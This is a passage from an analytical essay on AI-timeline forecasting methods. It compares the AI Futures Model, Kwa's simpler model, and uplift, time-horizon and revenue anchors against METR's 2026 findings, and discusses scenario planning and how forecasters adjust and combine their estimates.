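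The grades are also weak evidence of whether the gap estimates were right. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so the grades test the scenario and not the sum of the gaps. The graded predictions covered things like revenue, computing power and benchmark scores, but not how long AI would take to progress from doing tidy tasks to doing vague ones.

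Benchmark scores also can't settle a disagreement about what benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still forecast very different dates if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. Epoch calls this an important difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

The gap estimates are testable in principle, because Lifland and Jurkovic tied each one to something an AI either can or cannot do, but they noted that the necessary benchmarks did not exist. The closest substitute so far is the 18-fold difference between AI's time horizons on METR's tasks and on OpenAI's research tasks. That is 4.2 doublings, or about 19 months at the 4.5-month doubling time the forecasters used. Lifland had allowed about 12 months for complexity, feedback, parallel projects and specialization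 together, and FutureSearch had allowed about 34. But if most of the 18-fold difference comes from how people counted the hours, even Lifland's 12 months would be too long.

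## How do newer models build research steps into a trend?

After *AI 2027*, its forecasters stopped adding a separate delay for each ability that a benchmark doesn't measure. Their December 2025 AI Futures Model simulates the research itself, calculating how quickly coding, experiments and research taste improve AI software. It uses a measured trend mostly to set how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The model can therefore represent several bottlenecks at once. But much simpler calculations give similar dates, and the acceleration METR reported in November 2026 was far faster than the forecasters had expected from the model.

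### Earlier models that divided research into tasks

The approach comes from Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and from GATE, a model by Epoch AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes both. Each model starts by using the human brain to estimate how much effective compute training artificial general intelligence would need. It then divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows.

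A key input is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do them all. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 1,000-fold gap means that people remain a bottleneck for three years after AI reaches 20%, and a million-fold gap extends that to six years.

Davidson's original settings gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With newer figures, but no change in how it divides research, his model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about ten years earlier. The GATE model gives 2034.

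### From coding labour to better software

In the AI Futures Model, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. Coders working in parallel partly get in each other's way, so the benefit grows only with the square root of their number. Ten times the coding labour therefore gives about 3.2 times the benefit.

The model then combines coding labour with experiment compute, using the constant-elasticity function described earlier with θ at about −0.15. If the two inputs have equal weight, increasing effective coding labour 3.2 times with the same chips produces about 1.7 times as many experiments. The forecasters' 90% range for how much research would speed up with unlimited coding labour was very wide, from 2x to 201x.

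Research taste multiplies the result:

research effort = research taste × number of experiments

If each experiment is also twice as valuable, research effort rises about 3.5 times. That effort goes into the earlier equation for software progress, which accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding and choose better experiments. That raises research effort again.

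In the model, AI's taste has little effect at first. AI replaces only the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the laboratory's taste is the average of everyone who remains. An AI that beats the worst fifth of researchers barely changes that average, but once it beats the best researcher, any further improvement raises the whole laboratory's research effort. Coding is therefore the first human bottleneck to disappear, when the Automated Coder arrives, and taste is the second, when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives.

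### How a trend fixes the milestone

The simulation shows how effective compute grows, but the forecasters also need to know how much an Automated Coder requires. In December 2025 they got this from METR's time horizons. They estimated how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes, chose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and calculated the required effective compute from those two figures.

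Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes three times as much effective compute, and the milestone is ten doublings away. Reaching it then takes about 59,000 times today's effective compute (3¹⁰). If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the wait is 4.8 years. If a chip shortage cuts that growth to fivefold a year, the wait is 6.8 years. Someone who simply extended the time-horizon trend would get 4.8 years in both cases.

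The date still depends on the horizon the forecasters choose. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he requires at 80% success from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. Both he and Lifland also cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

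### Why better modelling moved the date by three to five years

With Lifland's median settings, the *AI 2027* time-horizon method gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder if growth in the horizon kept accelerating, and September 2028 if it did not. The new model gave December 2031, which is about five years later than the first date and three and a quarter years later than the second. The forecasters explain the five-year difference roughly as follows:

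| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly about the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiment compute limits research | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of a year came from new measurements, which showed horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than Lifland had assumed. Most of the rest came from bottlenecks that the old method had left out or underestimated.

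Newer models account for ideas getting harder to find. In the old method, if AI doubled research effort and kept it doubled, three years of work would produce six years of software progress. Under the equation for software progress, with β = 1 and software efficiency normally tripling each year, the same three years would produce only about three years and seven months of progress. The laboratory moves ahead at first but reaches the harder problems sooner. Its lead never exceeds about seven and a half months, the time software normally takes to double in efficiency.

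The forecasters were right to fix this, but they also lowered their estimates of how much AI would help before it could automate coding. About half of that reduction came from correcting the bug described earlier, and half from choosing a more pessimistic method of filling in the intervening years.

The second half now looks doubtful. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's November findings that AI is speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 1.7x, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The old method overestimated how far early AI help would advance research, but its estimate of how much help there would be may have been more accurate.

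### Time horizon, uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the forecasters added coding uplift and revenue as other ways to anchor the Automated Coder milestone. They still use time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because it is a clearer guide to the milestone and because the forecasters expect uplift minus one to grow more steadily with effective compute than the time horizon does. They accept that time horizons are easier to measure.

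For the revenue anchor, the forecasters relate the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points so far, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. If an Automated Coder corresponded to ten times today's revenue, it would be about a year away on that trend. The forecasters expect revenue to grow more slowly, by five to seven times a year, and at sixfold growth the wait would be about 15 months. Revenue also depends on factors that have little to do with coding ability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

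With the uplift anchor, the forecasters enter the current uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model uses these to calculate the capability level for the Automated Coder, which they would otherwise choose themselves. Fast growth implies that the hardest coding tasks are not far beyond those AI can already do.

That inference could fail if a few tasks are much harder than the rest. A reader of the August update objected that a large speed-up for human coders doesn't show that AI could work without them. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, worries about a related bottleneck in AI's judgement and alignment (how far it does what people intend). Problems with these already reduce uplift, so the trend should allow for them. But uplift could grow more slowly if AI's technical skills improve faster than its judgement and alignment, and can't make up for those problems.

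The three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had chosen his settings without working out the results, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. But it is fairly weak evidence, because the same people chose the settings for all three anchors. The forecasters admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland saw the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift settings. All three anchors also use the same simulation of research, so a mistake in it would affect every date.

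The August version corrected one such mistake, which was counting AI's help twice. The earlier version used today's rate of progress as the rate without AI, then added AI's help on top. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months partly because AI already makes effective compute grow 1.2 times as fast. A forecaster who treats four months as the pace without AI and then applies the 1.2x speed-up will expect a doubling every 3.3 months.

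### The uplift calculation

The simple version of the uplift forecast has three inputs:

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

With Kokotajlo's values of 2x, five months and 20x, the wait is 5 × log₂(19), or the 21 months calculated earlier. If uplift is really 1.5x today, its excess over 1x is half as large, so it needs one more doubling and the wait is five months longer. The table shows what happens to the forecast when one input changes at a time:

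| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.5x | 5 months | 20x | 26 months | October 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | March 2030 |
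| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The current value of 4x comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and the current value of 1.04x is based on METR's trial, which Kokotajlo treats as giving roughly a lower bound. The 32x is the median result from the full model. Kokotajlo thinks the true figure is a little lower because the model leaves out the fact that companies can also use AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

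The uplift at the milestone has little effect on the wait, because raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling. The doubling time matters much more, since the wait is proportional to it.

The doubling time estimated from Anthropic's two staff surveys may also be right even if employees exaggerated somewhat. If they reported twice the true excess in both surveys, only the starting value would be wrong. If they exaggerated more in the second survey, perhaps because AI had become more exciting, the growth rate would be wrong too. Taken at face value, the surveys imply one doubling every two months. The second survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and the forecasters corrected for this to get about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt believed growth was slower.

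### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa built a smaller model in February 2026 because he found the AI Futures Model very complex and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. His model, which he described in a note for METR, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He spent about 15 hours building it and writing it up.

His first equation gives the rate at which software efficiency A improves:

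dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so dividing L by 1 − f gives the labour available for each one, as in Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and computing power help.

The second equation gives the share of tasks AI can do:

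f = 1 / (1 + (H / (A × C))^v)

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how quickly automation advances beyond that point. With v = 1/3, a 20-fold increase in effective compute raises the share from 50% to 73%. Further 20-fold increases raise it to 88%, then 95%, then 98%.

Kwa assumed AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. He also assumed staff would double and computing power would grow 2.6-fold each year until 2029, then grow more slowly. These inputs give the 2032 median for 99% automation mentioned earlier.

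The date is most sensitive to β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and to v, which sets how much progress further automation needs. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, 99% automation comes in 2034. It comes after 2036 only if β is high and further automation also needs a lot of progress. The balance between labour and computing power matters surprisingly little because both are growing quickly.

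To be cautious, Kwa assumes that AI never takes over all the work, that plentiful AI work cannot make up for scarce human work, and that growth in the time horizon doesn't accelerate on its own. But his curve for f, the share of work AI does, is optimistic about the hardest tasks. Once AI does most of the work, each 20-fold increase in effective compute removes nearly two thirds of what people still do, however little is left. If judging experiments is far harder to automate than everything else, f could stay at 90% for years. Kwa's model cannot represent this because it treats coding and research taste as a single kind of work.

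### Why the two models give different dates

Kwa's model and the simple uplift forecast use nearly the same curve. In Kwa's model, the uplift to human labour is 1 / (1 − f), so uplift minus one is f / (1 − f). This quantity grows exponentially as long as effective compute does, and Kokotajlo's calculation assumes the same exponential growth in uplift minus one.

The speeds are different. At Kwa's starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). With v = 1/3, uplift minus one then doubles every 9.7 months, and Kwa's full range for v gives doubling times from 4.9 to 13.6 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range. Kwa's milestone is also further away, because automating 99% of research means an uplift of 100x instead of 20x. If both start from 2x in August 2026 and growth stays constant, the dates are:

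| Doubling time | 20x uplift | 100x uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | May 2028 | May 2029 |
| 9.7 months | January 2030 | December 2031 |

The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo's figures are for coding, while Kwa's cover all research. Still, two numbers can explain a difference of about three and a half years, and neither depends on how many parameters a model has.

### One parameter that can move the date by 21 years

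Kwa objects that one setting can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before.

The setting's effect builds up over many doublings. Suppose the milestone is 12 doublings away and the first takes 5.5 months. If they all take equally long, the wait is 5.5 years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it is 3.3 years, and if each takes 10% more, it is 9.8 years. In the AI Futures Model, doublings also depend on effective compute, so late ones can take even longer if computing power is growing slowly by then.

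Kokotajlo reported a similar problem in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. With his other settings unchanged, replacing accelerating growth with steady growth moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Steady growth with a four-month doubling time gave 2030. As the dispute over *AI 2027* showed, several curves can fit the existing measurements yet imply very different futures.

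Kwa thinks uplift would give a much narrower range, and the uplift table partly supports him, since its dates all fall within about two and a half years of each other. But combining two of the pessimistic values, a current uplift of 1.04x and a doubling time of ten months, would delay the Automated Coder until about the start of 2034. Better measurements of uplift could rule out that combination. It is harder to see what measurement would show how quickly time horizons will grow after they reach several years.

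### Testing the models

Past data cannot properly test either model. Kwa would like to run his model on data from before 2026, but he thinks this is probably not feasible because AI automated very little research before 2025. With f close to zero, his first equation contains only human labour, computing power and the growing difficulty of research, so a good match with the past might support his value for β but would not test v. The AI Futures Project has compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, which checks the scenario's overall pace but not how research inputs combine.

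METR's November assessment was the first good test of the AI Futures Model, and the model did badly. In August, even the model's most aggressive distribution, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by at least 1.7x in November.

Kwa's simpler model would have done no better. If AI could already do half the work in January 2026, and automation speed and the effect of labour had the most favourable values in his ranges, AI would have made labour about 4.6 times as productive by October. Research output would have been about 1.7 times as high as without AI. But at Kwa's starting rates, software accounts for about 63% of the growth in effective compute, and faster research doesn't speed up the rest, so overall progress would have been only about 1.4 times as fast.

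For AI to speed up overall progress by 1.7x, software has to improve about 2.1 times as fast. If research output grows as labour to the power 0.25, that takes about 20 times the labour. At 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, it takes about eight times. The 12x that Anthropic's employees reported is between those figures, so the models may have been roughly right about how labour affects research and wrong about how quickly AI would add labour.

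Some of the acceleration might come from more compute for experiments rather than from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experiment compute is a likely cause. In Kwa's equation with ζ = 0.65, tripling experiment compute would double research output with no help from AI. If experiment compute did contribute, METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration would be too high, and the models' failure would be less serious.

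METR's range for the acceleration was also wide. The low end was 1.3x, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, its effect would be only about 1.2x. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range, and METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### What the extra detail adds

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive using several simple methods and the full model. For the full model, they kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026:

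| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability-index point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI automates each task | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, matching simulations only | February 2027 |

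The full model gives the earliest date, mainly because it lets AI speed up research further and usually starts the AI with better research taste. In December 2025, extra detail had made the forecast later. Modelling research more fully therefore does not always produce longer timelines.

The February 2027 date is also fragile. It comes from simulations that were very unusual under the original settings, and if the model went wrong because it left something out, they may match the speed-up for the wrong reason. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's contribution then had to grow more slowly than in most of the simulations that matched in November. The forecasters looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

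A forecaster can check some of the full model's implications. In the median simulation that matches November's speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. P-Zero's preliminary test, which put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, supports this. The papers that Kirgis's agents wrote with an earlier model count against it, as does Anthropic's finding that its models rarely improved on researchers' good choices. If further tests showed that AI's taste was well below the median researcher's, a forecaster would have a reason to distrust the February date that extending uplift alone would not provide.

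The full model's detail also helps answer questions about particular bottlenecks, such as what would happen if a company's supply of chips stopped growing, or if AI became excellent at coding while its research taste stayed poor. The simple uplift calculation cannot answer these questions, though the full model's answers depend on guesses such as the effect of unlimited coding labour. For a first estimate of when the Automated Coder will arrive, the three-input calculation is nearly as good, and readers can easily see which input they disagree with.

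The full model is least reliable when it goes beyond AI research. Its developers call their conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, but in November they still gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with longer timelines expect the delay to come afterwards, for example because companies will struggle to collect data in other fields. METR's report may persuade them that a Superhuman AI Researcher is close, but it gives them no reason to change their minds about the later delay.

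## Should the analysis set the forecast or only inform judgement?

People who build detailed models of AI research seldom adopt the dates their own models produce. They usually adjust them later to allow for mistakes and for obstacles the models leave out. This looked wise in 2025, but by November 2026 the same forecasters expected AI to automate research years before their adjusted dates. Other researchers think forecasters should put less effort into predicting dates and use their analysis to describe possible futures.

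### The case for an explicit model

AI forecasters have to weigh many arguments at once, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that a model lets them do this openly instead of in their heads. The model has also helped its developers see which arguments matter most. Only some of its settings come from data and the rest are guesses, but readers can replace any guess they disagree with and see how the forecast date changes.

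This is most useful for tracing a disagreement to its source. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median settings gave June 2028 for the Automated Coder and Lifland's gave November 2029. When a reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked why, Lifland replaced two of Kokotajlo's settings with his own, one after the other:

| Setting replaced | Kokotajlo's value | Lifland's value | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
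| None | | | June 2028 |
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | 4 months | 4.5 months | October 2028 |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs at 80% success | 1 year | 125 years | December 2029 |

Those two settings account for the whole gap between the models' dates, and most of it comes from the required horizon. Lifland thinks he and Kokotajlo differ on the horizon because Kokotajlo would accept a less reliable AI, and because they count time differently for jobs that many people do in parallel. Two people can make progress on questions like these more easily than on whether AI is improving "fast".

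But the two men's stated medians, mid-2028 and mid-2030, were about two years apart, so the settings explain only about 17 months of the gap. Lifland attributed the rest mainly to a "pure vibes-level difference". To Kokotajlo, recent progress in coding agents feels as if it leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while to Lifland it feels slower, and the model cannot resolve that difference.

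Publishing a model also lets outsiders find mistakes in it, which they can't do with an intuition. For example, titotal found mistakes in the *AI 2027* forecast.

### The case against trusting its dates

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) decline to give a date for artificial general intelligence because they think such precision would mislead. They rate several kinds of evidence for consistency and independence. Growth in computing power, investment, and the general shift towards earlier forecasts rate "high". Predictions of a specific date rate "low", because no one has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence and small changes to a model's settings can greatly change the date it predicts.

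They also complain that a single team builds each influential model and that few outsiders try to reproduce the results. The *AI 2027* forecast supports their complaint, because two outside critics prompted corrections that moved one of its medians by more than two years. There is no reason to think other models contain fewer mistakes just because fewer people have checked them.

However, distrust of models is not a reason to trust experts' intuitions. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions.

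The RAND report itself warrants some caution. Three language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did most of the drafting, while researchers directed and checked the work. The researchers had to remove references to nonexistent papers and correct overstated claims. The report reviews other people's work and contains no new data, so its ratings are judgements too.

A forecaster can publish a model's date without adopting it as their own forecast. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default settings give a median arrival date of 2036, but that these settings only extend historical trends and do not represent what Epoch's staff believe all things considered. This disclaimer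 is honest, but readers still have to guess how far the staff would move the date, and in which direction.

### Scenarios instead of dates

Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts the way military planners treat the possibility of a surprise attack. Planners prepare for an attack because it is plausible and would be terrible, without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues argue that the useful question is how to prepare for a range of futures, not when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

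Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, include an example of this approach, a set of scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help |
| Progress slows | Longer tasks as a useful assistant, but without a robust ability to learn new skills |
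| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work as well as people or better |

Bottleneck analysis is clearly useful here, because bottlenecks account for much of the difference between the scenarios. In the second scenario, shortages of hardware, data and energy slow the growth of computing power, and companies struggle to build AI that keeps learning. In the third, companies overcome these problems. A planner can use the analysis to learn what to watch for, even if nobody estimates how many months of delay a shortage would cause.

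The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible and gave no probabilities, but even such scenarios go out of date. By November 2026, AI could complete week-long tasks about half the time on METR's tests, which makes it harder to believe that AI will still struggle with tasks of a few hours in 2030.

Scenarios do not remove the need to think about dates either. Sarma and colleagues say that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has "limited operational consequence", but they also admit that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready if AI arrives very soon. A three-year safety programme that starts in early 2027 would be in time for an arrival in 2030 but too late for one in 2027. A government that cannot prepare for everything therefore has to judge how likely each date is.

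Their most practical suggestion is to agree in advance on events that would trigger a change of plan. For example, planners should reconsider longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They could apply this test with a list of research tasks, but they would first have to define "substantially". If it means level 4 on Epoch's scale, Anthropic's August 2026 ratings put the company at 26%, about halfway to the trigger. If level 3 is enough, the company had already passed the trigger.

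### How forecasters adjust their models

The forecast a person states after allowing for what the model leaves out is called an all-things-considered forecast. The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish both versions, so readers can compare them:

| Forecaster and date | Model's output | Stated forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2030 | Unknown mistakes in the model |
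| Lifland, December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Unknown mistakes and limits on data |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | 2029 | 2030 | Caution |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Model's median | One month earlier | Pace of progress compared with *AI 2027* |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 70% by January 2030 | 60% by January 2030 | The model seemed too confident |

(The first row is for the superhuman coder and the others are for the Automated Coder.)

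In December 2025, Lifland also moved the date by which he was 90% sure of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. He wanted to add less time for unknown mistakes than he had in April, because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly. But with limits on data included, he added about a year and a half in total, similar to the first adjustment.

Kokotajlo's reasoning that month is harder to follow. He felt intuitively that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, and he had private information that pointed to an earlier date. He nevertheless added a year to the model's dates to be cautious. He also widened the distribution at both ends, giving a 9% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still having no artificial general intelligence in 2050.

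### Which adjustments rest on evidence?

Lifland added time because he thought doing so had worked before. He had forecast 2030 when the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. The corrected model gave March 2030. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so this only compares one forecast with another. In November 2026 he and his colleagues judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also do all the coding, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the original December 2028 forecast and every date in the table were too late.

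Unknown mistakes justify a wider distribution more clearly than a later median. Suppose a model gives a wait of five years but could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so that the true wait could be anywhere from two and a half to ten years. The range extends twice as far on the late side as on the early side, which gives a forecaster good reason to make her latest dates later. To move the median as well, she needs some reason to think that the mistakes mostly make the model's forecasts too early. Lifland had such a reason in 2025, because the known errors had mostly done that. The model did not predict the acceleration at Anthropic, however, which suggests the opposite.

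Lifland's allowance for data is easier to assess. The model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, but he thought data might be scarcer than that, especially if AI-generated data proved unreliable. METR has since looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and seen no evidence of major ones over the next year, though with little confidence. A forecaster who had added six months for data could now reasonably remove some of that time, but she has no similar finding to help her decide how much to remove for "unknown mistakes".

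Halstead's adjustment shows how specific reasons for changing a forecast can conflict with a general feeling about it. According to the AI Futures Project, he listed several things the model had missed that pointed to an earlier date. Early test results suggested that AI's research taste was better than he had assumed, companies seemed likely to spend more on computing than the model's figures from the previous December allowed for, and progress in pretraining might run above trend in 2026. He also listed a possible bottleneck in AI's judgement and alignment, and unknown factors, which pointed to a later date. He then moved the forecast later because the model's probabilities felt too high. Three months later, METR's report gave more support to the specific points in favour of an earlier date than to that feeling.

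His numbers become easier to examine when written as a choice between two views. He cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He would have got the same result by trusting the model three quarters of the time and giving the remaining quarter to a much slower forecast, with a 30% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035:

¾ × 70% + ¼ × 30% = 60%

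¾ × 90% + ¼ × 50% = 80%

Other combinations would fit too, but this form lets readers ask whether a one-in-four chance that the model is badly wrong is reasonable, and whether the slower forecast is slow enough.

Halstead did use an explicit rule for a different date, the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. He worried that real research has more steps that must happen in sequence than the model includes, so he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum wait of six months after the Automated Coder. A simulation with a two-month wait, for example, would keep it three quarters of the time and have six months otherwise, for an average of three months. The 25% and the six months are guesses, but readers can see where the bottleneck enters the forecast and how much it adds.

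Kokotajlo's one-month change in August was small, but he based it on a record of predictions and outcomes. He estimated that the world was moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which he took to imply an Automated Coder in mid-2027. His simple uplift calculation gave May 2028. Moving one month across the ten- or eleven-month gap between those dates amounts to giving the record about a tenth of the weight.

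He had also said in December 2025 that he would expect earlier dates if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later ones if it no more than doubled. By August, the group was using a median growth rate of five to seven times a year for the leading company. Writing down a rule like this in advance makes it harder for a forecaster to explain away an inconvenient result.

### Lessons from forecasting medicine costs

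Forecasters in other fields have long corrected statistical models using their own judgement. OTexts' *Key principles*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, describes how the Australian government predicts its spending on subsidised medicines, a budget of more than A$7 billion a year. A model extends past trends in 672 series. It has no data on medicines not yet in the scheme or policies not yet in force, so officials estimate those effects themselves.

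Rob Hyndman, who co-wrote the textbook, reviewed the process and found that using judgement for new medicines and new policies gave better forecasts than the model alone. He also found that officials handled the two very differently. For a new medicine, the manufacturer has to submit detailed estimates of patient numbers and market share. A committee reviews them before and after the medicine joins the scheme, and for some medicines officials compare the forecast with actual use after one and two years. For a new policy, a small team, often mainly one person, made an estimate with little documentation and usually no formal review.

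Hyndman recommended that at least two people from different parts of the organisation forecast each policy's effects and write down their assumptions, and that a committee check the results a year later.

This is a single case, and the textbook does not say how large the improvement was. But the case suggests that judgement is likely to help when forecasters know about particular changes that could not appear in past data, as the officials did. Lifland's worry about data is of that kind, unlike a general sense that a model is too confident. AI forecasters also get much less feedback than the officials, because a medicine's sales are known within a year or two, while an AI milestone may be decades away.

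Forecasters could still borrow the procedure. Lifland already publishes a list of the adjustments he considered. If forecasters recorded the size of each adjustment in months and set a date to review it, they could remove individual adjustments as evidence came in and learn which kinds had helped.

OTexts adds that the people who make a forecast should not also use it, because managers tend to predict the sales they hope for. Sarma and colleagues similarly want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and point out that the companies investing most in AI often have the most aggressive timelines. The AI Futures Project does not build AI, but it publishes policy proposals alongside its forecasts, so it does not meet OTexts' standard either.

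### Combining several forecasts

A forecaster with several methods does not have to choose between them. The AI Futures Project, for example, combined the results from its three anchors (time horizon, coding uplift and revenue) in a weighted mixture. For any date, the combined probability is

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

where each P is one method's probability that the milestone has arrived by then, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives uplift half the weight, time horizon 30% and revenue 20%, and the three methods give chances of 60%, 40% and 50% by the end of 2028. Her combined forecast is 30% + 12% + 10%, or 52%.

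Averaging the dates from different methods is not the same as mixing their forecasts. If one method points firmly to 2028 and another to 2034, the average is 2031, which is unlikely under both methods. An equal mixture puts half of the probability around 2028 and half around 2034. The mixture is better when the forecaster does not know which method is right. Averaging makes sense when each method is a noisy measurement of the same thing, because the errors then partly cancel.

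How much they cancel depends on whether the methods make the same mistakes. If n forecasts each have a standard error σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

standard error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

For three forecasts with a standard error of 24 months each, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 13.9 months | 42% |
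| 0.5 | 19.6 months | 18% |
| 0.8 | 22.3 months | 7% |
| 1 (identical) | 24 months | 0% |

When the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, four fifths of the variance comes from mistakes that all the forecasts share, and averaging does not reduce that part. Averaging even an unlimited number of methods of the same kind would reduce the standard error by only about 11% compared with using one.

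### Do three agreeing methods make a forecast safer?

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when his three anchors gave nearly the same date. Mixing the three distributions would not have added this confidence, because a mixture of identical distributions is the same distribution. He had to judge how much the agreement justified narrowing it, and make that adjustment by hand.

The three anchors use different data (METR's tests, company surveys and revenue figures) and could easily have pointed to different years, so their agreement is some evidence that none of them is wildly misleading.

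But the anchors share their authors and their simulation of research, and shared mistakes make agreement less surprising. If each method has a standard error of 24 months, the gap between two methods' estimates has a standard deviation of 34 months when their errors are independent, but only 15 months when the correlation is 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for these anchors, and it may be lower than 0.8. If it is 0.8, Kokotajlo should have narrowed his distribution by about 7%, which is too little to matter.

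The model did not predict the acceleration that METR reported in November, which is a reason to suspect a large error shared by the anchors. If the model missed it because of how it represents AI's help with research, checking whether the anchors agree could not have revealed the error.

Larger collections of forecasts have the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and think that this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. But they also warn in the same report that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. That warning weakens their argument from consistency. If survey respondents and market traders have read the same models and seen the same product launches, part of their apparent agreement is the same evidence counted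 several times.

A method developed by different people, with different data and a different structure, would be a better check than a fourth anchor. Kwa's model only partly qualifies because it comes from a different person but has almost the same uplift curve.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Forecasters can also leave a bottleneck unresolved and make a conditional forecast, which states what they would expect in each case. For example, Whitfill and colleagues give dates for a one-month time horizon with and without a slowdown in computing power. Someone who needs a single distribution can then combine the two cases in a weighted mixture.

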